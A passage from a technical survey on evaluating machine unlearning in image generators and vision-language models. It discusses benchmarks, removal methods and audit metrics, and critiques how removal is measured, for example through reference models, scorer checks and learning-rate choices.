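
#### Outside the data used for repair

A method that trains on retained data may preserve only the concepts in that data. To test this, Cheng and colleagues used captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that neither SalUn nor MiM-MU had trained on during removal.

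| Model | FID on COCO (lower is better) | Match with captions (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 37.3 | 0.2780 |
| SalUn | 49.7 | 0.2761 |
| MiM-MU | 34.4 | 0.2780 |

SalUn looked excellent on UnlearnCanvas despite the damage it causes, which is strong evidence that a benchmark should include scenes from outside the data the method uses for repair. The CLIP score detects almost none of this damage.

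MiM-MU's result is harder to interpret because its FID is better than the starting model's. Fine-tuning on stylised pictures had already made the starting model worse at ordinary photographs, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that MiM-MU reversed some of this loss. That improves the pictures, but it also means the removal changed more than the target. Comparing pictures generated from the same noise before and after removal would show how much else changed.

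#### A common set of tests

*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source library that runs 12 methods through the same tests to make them easier to compare. Some fine-tune the model, some edit its weights in one step, and others leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates an image. All start from Stable Diffusion v1.4 except SLD, which uses a version that its developers had already tuned for safety.

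The library has nine measures. One counts how often the model still produces inappropriate images when given prompts from I2P, a set of requests likely to elicit them. Three use adversarial prompts, which an automated search has designed to make the model produce the removed content again. Three assess image quality and how well images match the prompt, and two assess how well the model retains other concepts. Mansi and colleagues used all 12 methods to remove nudity and put the scores on a public leaderboard. They report large trade-offs between removal and image quality.

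A ranking of removal methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 may not hold for newer generators. Deng and colleagues removed ten kinds of object at once from SDXL and Flux 1.0. After they applied each of eight earlier methods to Flux, a classifier still found the target in 76–86% of images, compared with 89% before removal. They used each method's published code with the recommended settings, which may suit older models better. Even so, choosing a method for Flux based on results from Stable Diffusion v1.4 would be a considerable risk.

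### Removing particular training images

*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces SISS, a method for the photographer's kind of request. Let $D$ be the full set of $n$ training images and $S$ the $k$ images to remove, and let $L$ be the average loss on a set. The loss on the images that remain is

$$L_{D\setminus S}=\frac{n}{n-k}\,L_D-\frac{k}{n-k}\,L_S.$$

Because of the minus sign, minimising this loss also raises the loss on the removed images, but only weakly. When one image is to be removed from 10,000, the second term has a weight of about 0.0001. SISS therefore multiplies that term by $1+s$, where the developer chooses $s$. It also estimates both terms from a single noisy image, made by adding noise to an image that comes from the full set half the time and from the forget set the other half.

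*ReTrack* (2025), which proposes a competing method, objects that this sampling only saves computation and that SISS depends on the strengthened second term, a form of gradient ascent. The formula supports this objection, because once $s$ is above zero, SISS no longer minimises the loss on the remaining images. SISS is therefore not just a faster way to continue training without the photograph, and it needs the same checks for general damage as gradient ascent.

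#### Why the similarity threshold matters

FID is almost useless for checking whether a single photograph has been removed, for the same reason that a single deletion barely changed the joint distribution in the counting model. The evaluator should instead generate images from the prompts that used to reproduce the photograph, using many different random seeds, and compare each result with the original. Copy-detection networks suit this comparison because cropping or recolouring a picture barely changes their features. An image counts as a copy if its similarity to the photograph is above a chosen threshold.

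The similarity threshold can decide the result. Suppose the generated images had a similarity of 0.90 to a photograph of a harbour before unlearning and 0.48 afterwards. The photograph would count as removed with a threshold of 0.50 but not with one of 0.45. A high threshold misses altered copies, while a low one counts any picture of the same harbour as a copy.

The evaluator can set the threshold by comparing the generated images with similar photographs that were never in the training data. If only 1% of those comparisons give a similarity above 0.35, then a similarity of 0.48 to the original is evidence that the model still retains something of it. Publishing the full range of similarities would let readers apply their own threshold.

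In a second test, the evaluator adds noise to the photograph itself, has the model remove it, and measures how closely the result resembles the original. The evaluator then repeats the procedure on comparable photographs from outside the training data to see how much of the resemblance comes from outlines still visible through the noise. If the model restores the photographer's pictures much better than the comparison photographs, it has probably retained some information about them.

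The number of requests a method can handle matters too. *Finding DoRI* (2025) applied SISS, one image at a time, to images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 had memorised. Of 112 images that the model could reproduce exactly, nine remained because the researchers couldn't supply the training data that SISS needs. An evaluator should count such cases as failed requests but report them separately from attempts that didn't work.

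### Removed or only concealed?

Some researchers argue that most methods conceal a concept by cutting the link between its name and the model's ability to draw it. Adversarial prompts provide some of the evidence, because they can only bring back a style that the model can still draw. When Zhang and colleagues used these prompts on UnlearnCanvas, unlearning accuracy (UA) fell below 60% for all nine methods. UCE's UA dropped from over 90% to under 50%.

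Deng and colleagues go further and test the model without a prompt. Their audit, which they take from earlier work, has four steps:

1. The original model draws a picture of the concept.
2. The tester adds noise to the picture, up to 60% of the way to pure noise.
3. The unlearned model removes the noise, with an empty prompt.
4. A classifier estimates how likely the result is to show the concept.

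The average estimate is the concept confidence score (CCS), and a low score suggests that the concept is gone. The audit repeats the steps with 50 pictures of each concept.

Many removal methods change only the layers through which the prompt influences the image. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the weights they edit make up 2.23% of the denoising network, so most of what the model has learned about shapes and textures stays unchanged. Deng and colleagues' method, AVCE, also edits the layers that relate different parts of the image. It first searches for inputs near the concept's name that could bring the concept back, and makes its edits at those inputs. It then fine-tunes both groups of layers, checking each separately so that neither can make up for changes in the other.

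The table shows their results for removing ten objects from SDXL. STEREO is an earlier method that its developers designed to resist adversarial prompts.

| Measure | Before removal | ESD | STEREO | AVCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target found, ordinary prompts | 87.2% | 77.8% | 72.2% | 8.2% |
| Target found, three adversarial attacks | 98–99% | 85–92% | 68–80% | 15–17% |
| CCS | – | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
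| FID | 11.9 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 14.9 |

AVCE is clearly the best of the three here. But the table is weak evidence that the older methods conceal concepts, because they hardly removed these objects. STEREO's model drew the target for 72% of ordinary prompts, so the audit predictably found it too. UCE and a related method, RECE, reduced the target to 0%, but only because their edited models had stopped producing usable pictures.

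The results for nudity support the criticism better. AdvUnlearn, another method built to resist attacks, reduced the exposed body parts that a detector found from 694 to 236, yet its CCS was 0.72. AVCE reduced them to 77 and had a CCS of 0.21.

#### What the audit needs for comparison

Even a model that had never trained on golf balls might restore a round white object from a noisy picture of one. Deng and colleagues report no audit scores for such a model, or for the original SDXL, so it is unclear what CCS would indicate successful removal. The comparison also favours AVCE, because its training uses signals modelled on the audit.

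Their second score, the concept retrieval score (CRS), has a more basic problem. They define it as the similarity between the restored picture and the original picture of the concept, so a high score should mean that the model has restored the concept, but they treat a high score as a sign of removal. Until somebody resolves this contradiction, evaluators should rely on CCS and look at the restored pictures.

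An evaluator could get the missing comparison with little compute by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on every UnlearnCanvas style except one and running the audit on the result. The best style to leave out would be one of the photo editor's own, such as "Magic Cube", because the base model probably didn't already know it. Van Gogh's style would be a poor choice, since Stable Diffusion learned it before the fine-tuning.

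#### Other signs of concealment

Further training can also reveal a hidden concept. Cheng and colleagues removed the "Abstractionism" style and then fine-tuned each model on randomly selected UnlearnCanvas pictures without that style. SalUn's UA fell from 89% to 11% after two passes through the data, so nearly nine in ten images showed the style again. After eight passes, UA had fallen from 100% to 23% for SDD, an older method similar to MiM-MU, and from 97% to 86% for MiM-MU.

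The choice of fine-tuning data made a large difference. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs of the objects instead lowered UA by only 7–10 points for all three methods, so a tester who used only those photographs would have missed SalUn's weakness. The study did not apply the same fine-tuning to a control model trained without the style. Some of the recovery could therefore come from learning similar styles, though this probably does not explain most of SalUn's 78-point drop.

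*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the generator's internal state into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The evaluator compares the most active features before and after removal. They should change for the target concept and stay the same for unrelated ones. This comparison can show where a removal method acted, but it doesn't prove that the generator can no longer draw the target, because it may still have another way to do so.

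#### When suppression is enough

A remaining trace of the concept isn't always a failure. Zhang and colleagues define the goal as preventing a model from generating the unwanted concept, and Mansi and colleagues describe it as suppressing the concept. A model that could rebuild a character from a noisy picture but never draws it for users meets either definition. If the studio's complaint is about images from an online service, and the company controls the model, that is probably enough. The evaluator should then focus on varied and adversarial prompts, and can treat a poor audit score as a warning that some untested prompt may still produce the character.

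Once the company releases the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, and Tu and colleagues point out that users can switch off methods that intervene only during generation. A claim that a concept or image has been removed from an open model should therefore include test results from after further training on several kinds of data.

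## Checking unlearning in vision-language models

A vision-language model can reveal the same fact, such as where a woman lives, when shown her photograph or when asked about her by name. If unlearning only stops the model from recognising her face, the model will fail to answer from the photograph but may still answer when given her name. Evaluators therefore have to ask both kinds of question. They also have to use photographs that the unlearning method did not train on, because the method can change the model's response to the few pictures it trained on without changing its response to other pictures of her.

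### What each benchmark can test

Most benchmarks follow TOFU, in which the developer fine-tunes a model on invented people and then removes some of them. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) uses 500 invented people with computer-generated faces, and 153 real celebrities to check for side effects. *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) gives faces to TOFU's 200 invented authors and includes 3,770 generated pictures of them. Sarwar and colleagues list three similar benchmarks: FIUBench, with 400 invented people; PEBench, with 200 invented people and a set of events; and UMU-Bench, with 500 invented and 153 real people. For OFFSIDE, the developer fine-tunes the model on misinformation about 80 real people. *ICU-Bench* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 invented medical reports and employment contracts instead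 of portraits.

Two benchmarks test unlearning of concepts the model learned in pre-training. *Single Image Unlearning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMUBench, which covers 20 concepts, such as Donald Trump. GEMMU (Chew and colleagues, October 2026) covers 139.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Where it learned this | Held-out test | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
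| MLLMU-Bench | Invented people | Fine-tuning | Altered photographs and reworded questions, forget set only | Possible |
| CLEAR | Invented authors | Fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| FIUBench | Invented people | Fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| MMUBench | How to recognise 20 real concepts | Pre-training | New images, forget set only | Impractical |
| PEBench | Invented people and events | Fine-tuning | Forget set only | Possible |
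| UMU-Bench | Invented people | Fine-tuning | No | Possible |
| OFFSIDE | Misinformation about real people | Fine-tuning | No | Possible |
| ICU-Bench | Private details in invented documents | Fine-tuning | Masked and text-only versions of the same documents | Possible |
| GEMMU | Real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits | Pre-training | New images and reworded questions, both sets | Impractical |

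"Possible" means that an evaluator can train a reference by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set.

CLEAR and FIUBench can be used to test whether an unlearned model behaves as if it had never trained on certain people, which is the aim of a deletion request. For CLEAR, Dontsov and colleagues trained a reference model on the retain set alone. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, note that FIUBench also has such a reference model and checks whether the model learned the invented people in the first place.

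MLLMU-Bench tests whether forgetting extends to new pictures of the same person. After gradient ascent on 5% of the people, LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell from 51.7% to 44.4%. The effect carried over to altered photographs and reworded questions, where accuracy fell from 47.9% to 38.4%. But accuracy on the people it should have remembered also fell, from 46.1% to 39.1%, about as much as on the original questions about the people it was meant to forget. Liu and colleagues compare the methods with the model before unlearning and give no scores for a retrained model, so their results don't show how far forget-set accuracy should have fallen.

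UMU-Bench tests whether knowledge disappears from a model's answers to both image questions and text questions. PEBench shows people in event scenes, so it can also test whether forgetting a person damages what the model knows about the event. OFFSIDE suits a developer who has to remove false claims about a real person from a model.

MMUBench has a narrower aim. The model should, for example, stop recognising Donald Trump in pictures but still know that he was president. The unlearning method trains on one image of each concept, and the evaluator tests the model on the remaining images, at least 49 per concept.

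ICU-Bench tests unlearning over a series of deletion requests. It has 100 requests, each covering seven people, and after every request the evaluator tests the model on those seven and everyone removed earlier. The documents used in the test need to be masked because a model that has forgotten a patient can still read the diagnosis from a fully visible medical report, so a correct answer wouldn't show whether the model remembers the patient. Wang and colleagues found that deleted information came back and that damage to retained knowledge built up, as it did when developers removed one style after another from an image generator.

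ICU-Bench's retain stability rate is the average change in accuracy on retained people from one batch of ten requests to the next, and lower is better. A model whose accuracy fell to zero in the first batch and stayed there would get a perfect score, so the evaluator has to report the accuracy itself as well.

### Real concepts and new images

For each concept in GEMMU, the unlearning method trains on five photographs and the evaluator tests the model on ten others. Chew and colleagues use this split both for concepts the model should forget and for those it should keep. The test questions also have new wording.

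The split matters because the methods often looked better on their training photographs, with lower accuracy on the forget set and higher accuracy on the retain set than on new photographs. The difference was much larger for questions with an image than for text-only questions. Testing the exact string may be enough for a secret such as a credit card number, because the string is fixed. Tokyo Tower looks different depending on the angle and the weather, so a model that no longer recognises it in five photographs may still recognise it in another.

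#### The learning rate can decide the winner

Benchmarks often train all methods with the same settings, but the choice of settings can change which method looks better. Chew and colleagues found this when comparing RMU with KL minimisation on LLaVA-1.5-7B. KL minimisation raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original's. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU was clearly better and KL minimisation seemed to have no effect, but at $5\times10^{-5}$, KL minimisation was much better.

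Chew and colleagues therefore tuned nine methods separately on LLaVA and on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. But on Qwen, six of the eight methods that have a learning rate ended up with the highest one they tried, so a higher rate might have suited some of them better. KL minimisation is the clearest case. The highest rate they tried for it on Qwen was $2\times10^{-5}$, less than half the rate that worked best on LLaVA, and accuracy on image questions about the forget set barely changed, going from 88.82% to 88.81%. Its seventh place on Qwen is therefore weak evidence against the method.

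### Recognising something and knowing about it

GEMMU tests each concept with both image and text questions. An image question might pair a picture of a cathedral with "Which country is this in?", while the text question gives the cathedral's name instead. The table shows LLaVA's results on multiple-choice questions, using only photographs that the methods did not use for training.

| Method | Forget set, image | Forget set, text | Retain set, image | Retain set, text |
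|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.86% | 79.89% | 72.29% | 80.00% |
| RMU | 4.54% | 74.11% | 65.74% | 75.86% |
| SCRUB | 19.17% | 75.19% | 69.50% | 80.03% |
| KL minimisation | 47.26% | 30.81% | 68.87% | 79.31% |
| Gradient difference | 4.33% | 0.00% | 48.49% | 69.29% |
| NPO | 72.08% | 79.34% | 69.18% | 77.93% |

RMU almost eliminated correct answers to image questions, but the model still answers 74.11% of text questions about the same concepts correctly. Even the small drop in text accuracy, 5.8 points on the forget set, is mostly general damage, because accuracy also fell by 4.1 points on the retain set. RMU broke the link between images and the knowledge needed to answer questions about them without removing that knowledge. The same happened on Qwen, where image accuracy fell from 88.82% to 2.48% and text accuracy only from 86.32% to 83.91%.

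Whether this is a failure depends on the request. It is close to what Li and colleagues want from a method on MMUBench. But it does not help someone who wants a model to stop revealing her address, because anyone who knows her name can still ask the model for it.

The example questions in GEMMU have four options, so a model that had never encountered a concept would get about 25% right by guessing. The models unlearned with RMU and gradient difference scored far lower, at 4.54% and 0.00%. They are probably avoiding the correct option or failing to give a valid answer, and reading some of their answers would show which.

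GEMMU's ranking rewards this behaviour. It subtracts a method's average score on the forget set from its average on the retain set, so scoring 0% on the forget set improves a method's ranking score more than scoring 25% does. Gradient difference came first on LLaVA even though it cut accuracy on image questions about retained concepts by almost 24 points. Gains on other types of question outweighed this loss, and its average retain score across multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-text questions rose from 56.8 to 62.6, probably because training on the retain set had taught the model the wording of the benchmark's answers. An average that rises during unlearning can therefore hide serious damage. Chew and colleagues acknowledge the loss on image questions and conclude that none of the nine methods solves the problem.

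### Is knowledge from pre-training harder to remove?

Invented people are convenient for testing, but deletion requests usually concern something the model learned in pre-training. Chew and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented authors from CLEAR and on invented landmarks, then compared unlearning these with unlearning real people and landmarks under the same settings. With NPO, accuracy on the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. The difference was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods barely worked and others badly damaged the model.

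They also give a mathematical argument. If the knowledge came from fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the model as it was beforehand. That model never knew the invented people, and going back to it costs nothing that it knew at the time. If the knowledge came from pre-training, no such earlier model exists. Let $g$ be the amount by which the model's score on the target has to fall. The argument then makes three assumptions:

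- Moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the target score by at most $Kd$, so the weights have to move by at least $g/K$.
- The model is already nearly as good as it can be on other concepts. To a first approximation, moving the weights by $d$ improves its score on them by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$.
- Any movement of the weights also costs those concepts at least $\mu d^2/2$.

The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it eventually outweighs the possible improvement. If $\varepsilon_0<\mu g/2K$, this has already happened by the time the weights have moved far enough to forget the target, and the loss on other concepts is at least

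$$\frac{\mu g^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0 g}{K}.$$

For example, let $g=0.4$, $K=2$, $\mu=1$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.05$. The weights have to move by at least 0.2. This causes a loss of at least 0.02 and a gain of at most 0.01 in the score on other concepts, so that score falls by at least 0.01.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about the penalty, which is that changing the weights in any direction harms other concepts. If some weights mattered only for recognising Tokyo Tower, the developer could change them without harming other concepts, and the assumption would be false. Chew and colleagues accept that the assumption is strong. They work out what would follow if a model's knowledge were thoroughly entangled, but don't show that it is.

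Going back to the earlier model removes fine-tuned knowledge without further training, but it only suits a developer who wants to undo the whole fine-tuning run. In MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR, the same run adds information about both the people the model should forget and those it should remember, so going back would erase both sets of information.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, and they suggest that success on invented people may not carry over to real ones. But with real concepts, nobody can train a reference model that has never seen them. Li and colleagues found a partial substitute by showing LLaVA 190 private photographs of people who could not have been in its training data. It gave vague or wrong answers such as "man", "woman" or "John", which suggests how a model that had really forgotten a face would respond. GEMMU's invented landmarks could serve the same purpose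 if the evaluator asked the model about them before fine-tuning it on them.

### Three checks before unlearning

Khan and colleagues study only fine-tuned knowledge so that they can train reference models. They argue that an unlearning score means little until the evaluator has checked the test itself, and they propose three checks. The conditioning check tests whether the model learned the forget set and whether copies of that set remain in the retain set. The measurement check tests whether the scorer can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The execution check tests whether the training code did what its designers intended.

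They drew 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images from each of two existing test collections, MMBench and ScienceQA, with 100 to forget and 900 to retain. They fine-tuned an original model on all 1,000 questions and a reference model on only the 900 to retain. For both, they trained only small added matrices with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model.

#### Duplicates and memorisation

MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 unique questions, because it repeats each question with the answer options in a different order. Suppose an evaluator picks 1,000 rows at random and puts 900 of them in the retain set. A typical forget question has two or three other copies, each with about a one-in-five chance of being in the retain set. About half of the forget questions therefore have a copy there, and a method that trains on retained data keeps training the model on questions it is supposed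 to forget. Khan and colleagues removed the duplicates by comparing the question, the sorted options and a small version of the image.

To pass the memorisation check, the original model's accuracy on the forget questions must be at least 15 percentage points higher than the reference model's. The two models' accuracies on the retain set must also be within three points of each other. The table gives four of the results.

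| Model and questions | Original, forget set | Reference, forget set | Gap | Gap in standard errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 4.4 | Pass |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 3.8 | Pass |
| Qwen, ScienceQA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 3.8 | Fail |
| LLaVA, MLLMU-Bench | 0.189 | 0.062 | 0.127 | 2.8 | Fail |

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that MLLMU-Bench fails at the chosen threshold of 0.15 but would pass at 0.12, and they give a better reason for leaving it out. The original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions, so an unlearning method could lower that figure by only about 13 points before reaching the reference. With 100 questions, differences between methods within that range would be hard to distinguish from chance.

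This objection also applies to the accepted settings, though less strongly, since their range is only 18 to 21 points. A fixed threshold is also arbitrary, since the gaps in the two ScienceQA rows are both 3.8 standard errors, yet one passes and the other fails. Reporting the gap and its uncertainty is more useful than reporting a pass or a fail.

The failure also has more to do with the training than with the dataset. When Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA much harder on a smaller set of MLLMU-Bench biographies, it named the right person in 62.2% of cases, while a reference model trained without those people never did. Evaluators using MLLMU-Bench should train the model until it can identify the people, and confirm that it can before unlearning anything.

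#### A scorer that can't tell right from wrong

Some evaluations leave the answer options out of the prompt and accept a response if the correct letter appears anywhere in it. Khan and colleagues applied this rule to LLaVA before any fine-tuning, and the model scored 0.87 on MMBench. It still scored 0.84 when they replaced the correct letter for each question with a wrong one, so the rule was detecting little more than the presence of letters in the text.

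With this scorer, the 0.18 gap between the original model and the reference shrank to 0.04 for the MMBench questions and −0.01 for ScienceQA. An evaluator would have concluded that the model had never memorised the questions. Putting the options back in the prompt mostly fixed this, but the rule still overrated models with garbled output. One NPO model scored 0.90 instead of 0.67 because its answers listed several letters.

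Scoring free text by word overlap has a similar problem. In the test with the MLLMU-Bench biographies, the model that had learned about the people scored 0.452 on a common overlap metric, and the one that hadn't scored 0.276. Biographies share a lot of wording, so a model can get a moderate score for describing the wrong person.

#### Mistakes in the training code

For the execution check, Khan and colleagues put suspected bugs back into their own code, one at a time. They trained a model on 100 ScienceQA questions to forget and 60 to retain, then measured how much more its accuracy rose on the forget questions than on unseen ones. The difference was 31 points with the correct code, 2 points when they trained for only one pass through the data, and −4 points when they computed the loss over the prompt and image as well as the answer. Neither mistake produced an error message, but either would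 have made every later unlearning score meaningless.

Two other suspected bugs turned out to be harmless. The memorisation check would catch both harmful bugs, so an evaluator with time for only one check should choose it.

### Distance from the retrained model

Khan and colleagues then applied six methods at three learning rates to three models of the LLaVA family. They repeated most runs with three random seeds, which gave 234 unlearned models. For each one they measured forget accuracy (FA) and retain accuracy (RA), the shares of forget and retain questions that it answered correctly. The distance from the reference is

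$$D=|\text{FA}-\text{FA}_{\text{ref}}|+|\text{RA}-\text{RA}_{\text{ref}}|.$$

The reference model for LLaVA on MMBench has a forget accuracy of 0.81 and a retain accuracy of 0.96. It can answer most of the forget questions without having trained on them, because the picture and general knowledge are often enough. The table compares two hypothetical unlearned models with the original.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Distance $D$ |
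|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19 |
| Light unlearning | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04 |
| Heavy unlearning | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.61 + 0.46 = 1.07 |

By forget accuracy alone, heavy unlearning "forgot" far more. By distance from the reference, it is more than five times worse than doing nothing.

CLEAR's published scores show a similar pattern. On its scales, the reference model scores 0.19 on the forget set and 0.51 on the retain set. The original model scores 0.35 and 0.51, a distance of 0.16 from the reference. A method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" scores 0.22 and 0.48, which reduces the distance to 0.06. Gradient ascent scores zero on both sets, a distance of 0.70. SCRUB hardly changed the model in CLEAR, although it ranked first on Qwen in GEMMU. This may be because CLEAR used the same settings for every method.

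Lower forget accuracy was a good sign only when the unlearning was gentle. Khan and colleagues call a model healthy if its retain accuracy is at least 0.70. Among the 170 healthy models, lower forget accuracy generally went with a smaller distance, but among the other 64 it almost always went with a larger one. On LLaVA at the lowest learning rate, ranking the six methods by lowest forget accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by smallest distance. On MMBench at the highest rate, it gave exactly the reverse order.

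The limit of 0.70 is generous, since a model can score 26 points below the reference on retained questions and still count as healthy. Moving it to 0.60 or 0.80 didn't change the main findings. One limitation of $D$ is that it counts a point of forget accuracy and a point of retain accuracy equally. It also uses only totals, so it can't show whether two models that each answer 81 of the 100 forget questions answer the same ones.

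Membership inference could not replace comparison with the reference model. Khan and colleagues measured how well a simple attack distinguished forget questions from unseen ones, and found no reliable link between the result and $D$. On MMBench, the attack worked better on BakLLaVA's reference model (0.19) than on the original model (0.01), although the reference model had never trained on the forget questions. Choosing the model with the lowest score would therefore have selected the original, which had memorised those questions.

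### Matching the scores but not the model

Of the 170 healthy models, 132 had a smaller $D$ than the original model, so unlearning usually moved the scores in the right direction. Khan and colleagues also compared what happens inside the models. Let $a_U(x)$ be the unlearned model's activations for question $x$ in the second-to-last layer of its language model, averaged over the tokens of the question and image. The activation distance is the average over the forget questions of

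$$\left\|a_U(x)-a_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|_2.$$

By this measure, 159 of the 170 models were farther from the reference than the original was. The other 11 were closer by at most 2.2%. The median increase in distance ranged from 13% to 31%, depending on the model and question set. But 65 of the 170 models were closer to the reference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the models' predictions.

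This is strong evidence that the methods don't reproduce the internal change that retraining would have made, but much weaker evidence that the forgotten answers are still in the model. If the original model is 10 units from the reference and unlearning moves it 6 units at right angles to the line between them, the new distance is $\sqrt{100+36}\approx11.7$, an increase of 17%, even if the change had nothing to do with the forget set. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that activation distance grows with the size of an update.

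The comparison also lacks a baseline. Khan and colleagues trained one original and one reference for each setting, with the same random seed, which may make the two unusually similar. A second reference with a different seed might also be farther from the first than the original is. If so, even exact retraining would fail this test. Training a few more references would show whether this happens, and the fine-tuning runs are small enough to make that practical.

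The lower a model's forget accuracy, the less often it agreed with the reference on test questions that neither had trained on. This was true even among the healthy models, so unlearning had changed behaviour well beyond the 100 questions.

### Reordered answers

A model may memorise that the answer to a question is "B" without learning the fact behind it. When Khan and colleagues moved each option to a new position, the gap between the original model and the reference fell from 0.18–0.21 to 0.05–0.11 for LLaVA and BakLLaVA. These two models had mostly memorised one form of the question. The researchers found no sign of hidden knowledge in these main experiments, as the unlearned models answered reordered versions of forgotten questions about as often as the reference did.

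They then trained LLaVA on every question with the answer options in four different orders, so that it had to learn the content of the answer. This time the gap stayed at 0.14 on a reversed order that the model had never seen. After unlearning, they took the ScienceQA forget questions that a model got wrong in the original order and counted how many it got right in all the other orders. The unlearned models recovered 25% of these questions and the reference 6%. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, so there was no clear effect.

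The ScienceQA result is a useful warning, but it comes from one model and one seed, and it needs repeating with more questions. The reference answered 82 of the 100 forget questions correctly, so its 6% is apparently one question out of 18, and a 95% interval for that rate runs from nearly zero to about 27%.

The two percentages are also calculated from different sets of questions. The questions that the reference gets wrong are hard, but unlearning can make a model fail on easy ones too. The unlearned model may then answer those easy questions correctly when the options are reordered, using general knowledge without remembering the training data. A fairer test would count only the questions that the reference gets wrong. If an unlearned model answered many of those correctly after the options were reordered, it would almost certainly have kept something from the forget set.

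### What an evaluation should report

Khan and colleagues end with a reporting protocol. It assumes that the evaluator can train a reference, which rules out most real deletion requests, but the advice on scorers, duplicates and learning rates applies to GEMMU's real concepts as well. They recommend that evaluators:

- confirm before unlearning that the model has memorised the forget set, and report the gap between the original and the reference on the training questions and on held-out versions of them;
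- remove duplicates that the forget and retain sets share;
- test the scorer on answers known to be right, answers known to be wrong, and placebo answers such as a randomly chosen wrong letter;
- compare every unlearned model with the retrained reference and with the original model, to show whether unlearning was better than doing nothing;
- try several learning rates, and judge forget accuracy by its distance from the reference's value;
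- allow in the statistics for the fact that runs with the same method or the same questions are not independent;
- publish the parts and weights of any combined score, show how much the result depends on the weights, and never present the score as proof of erasure.
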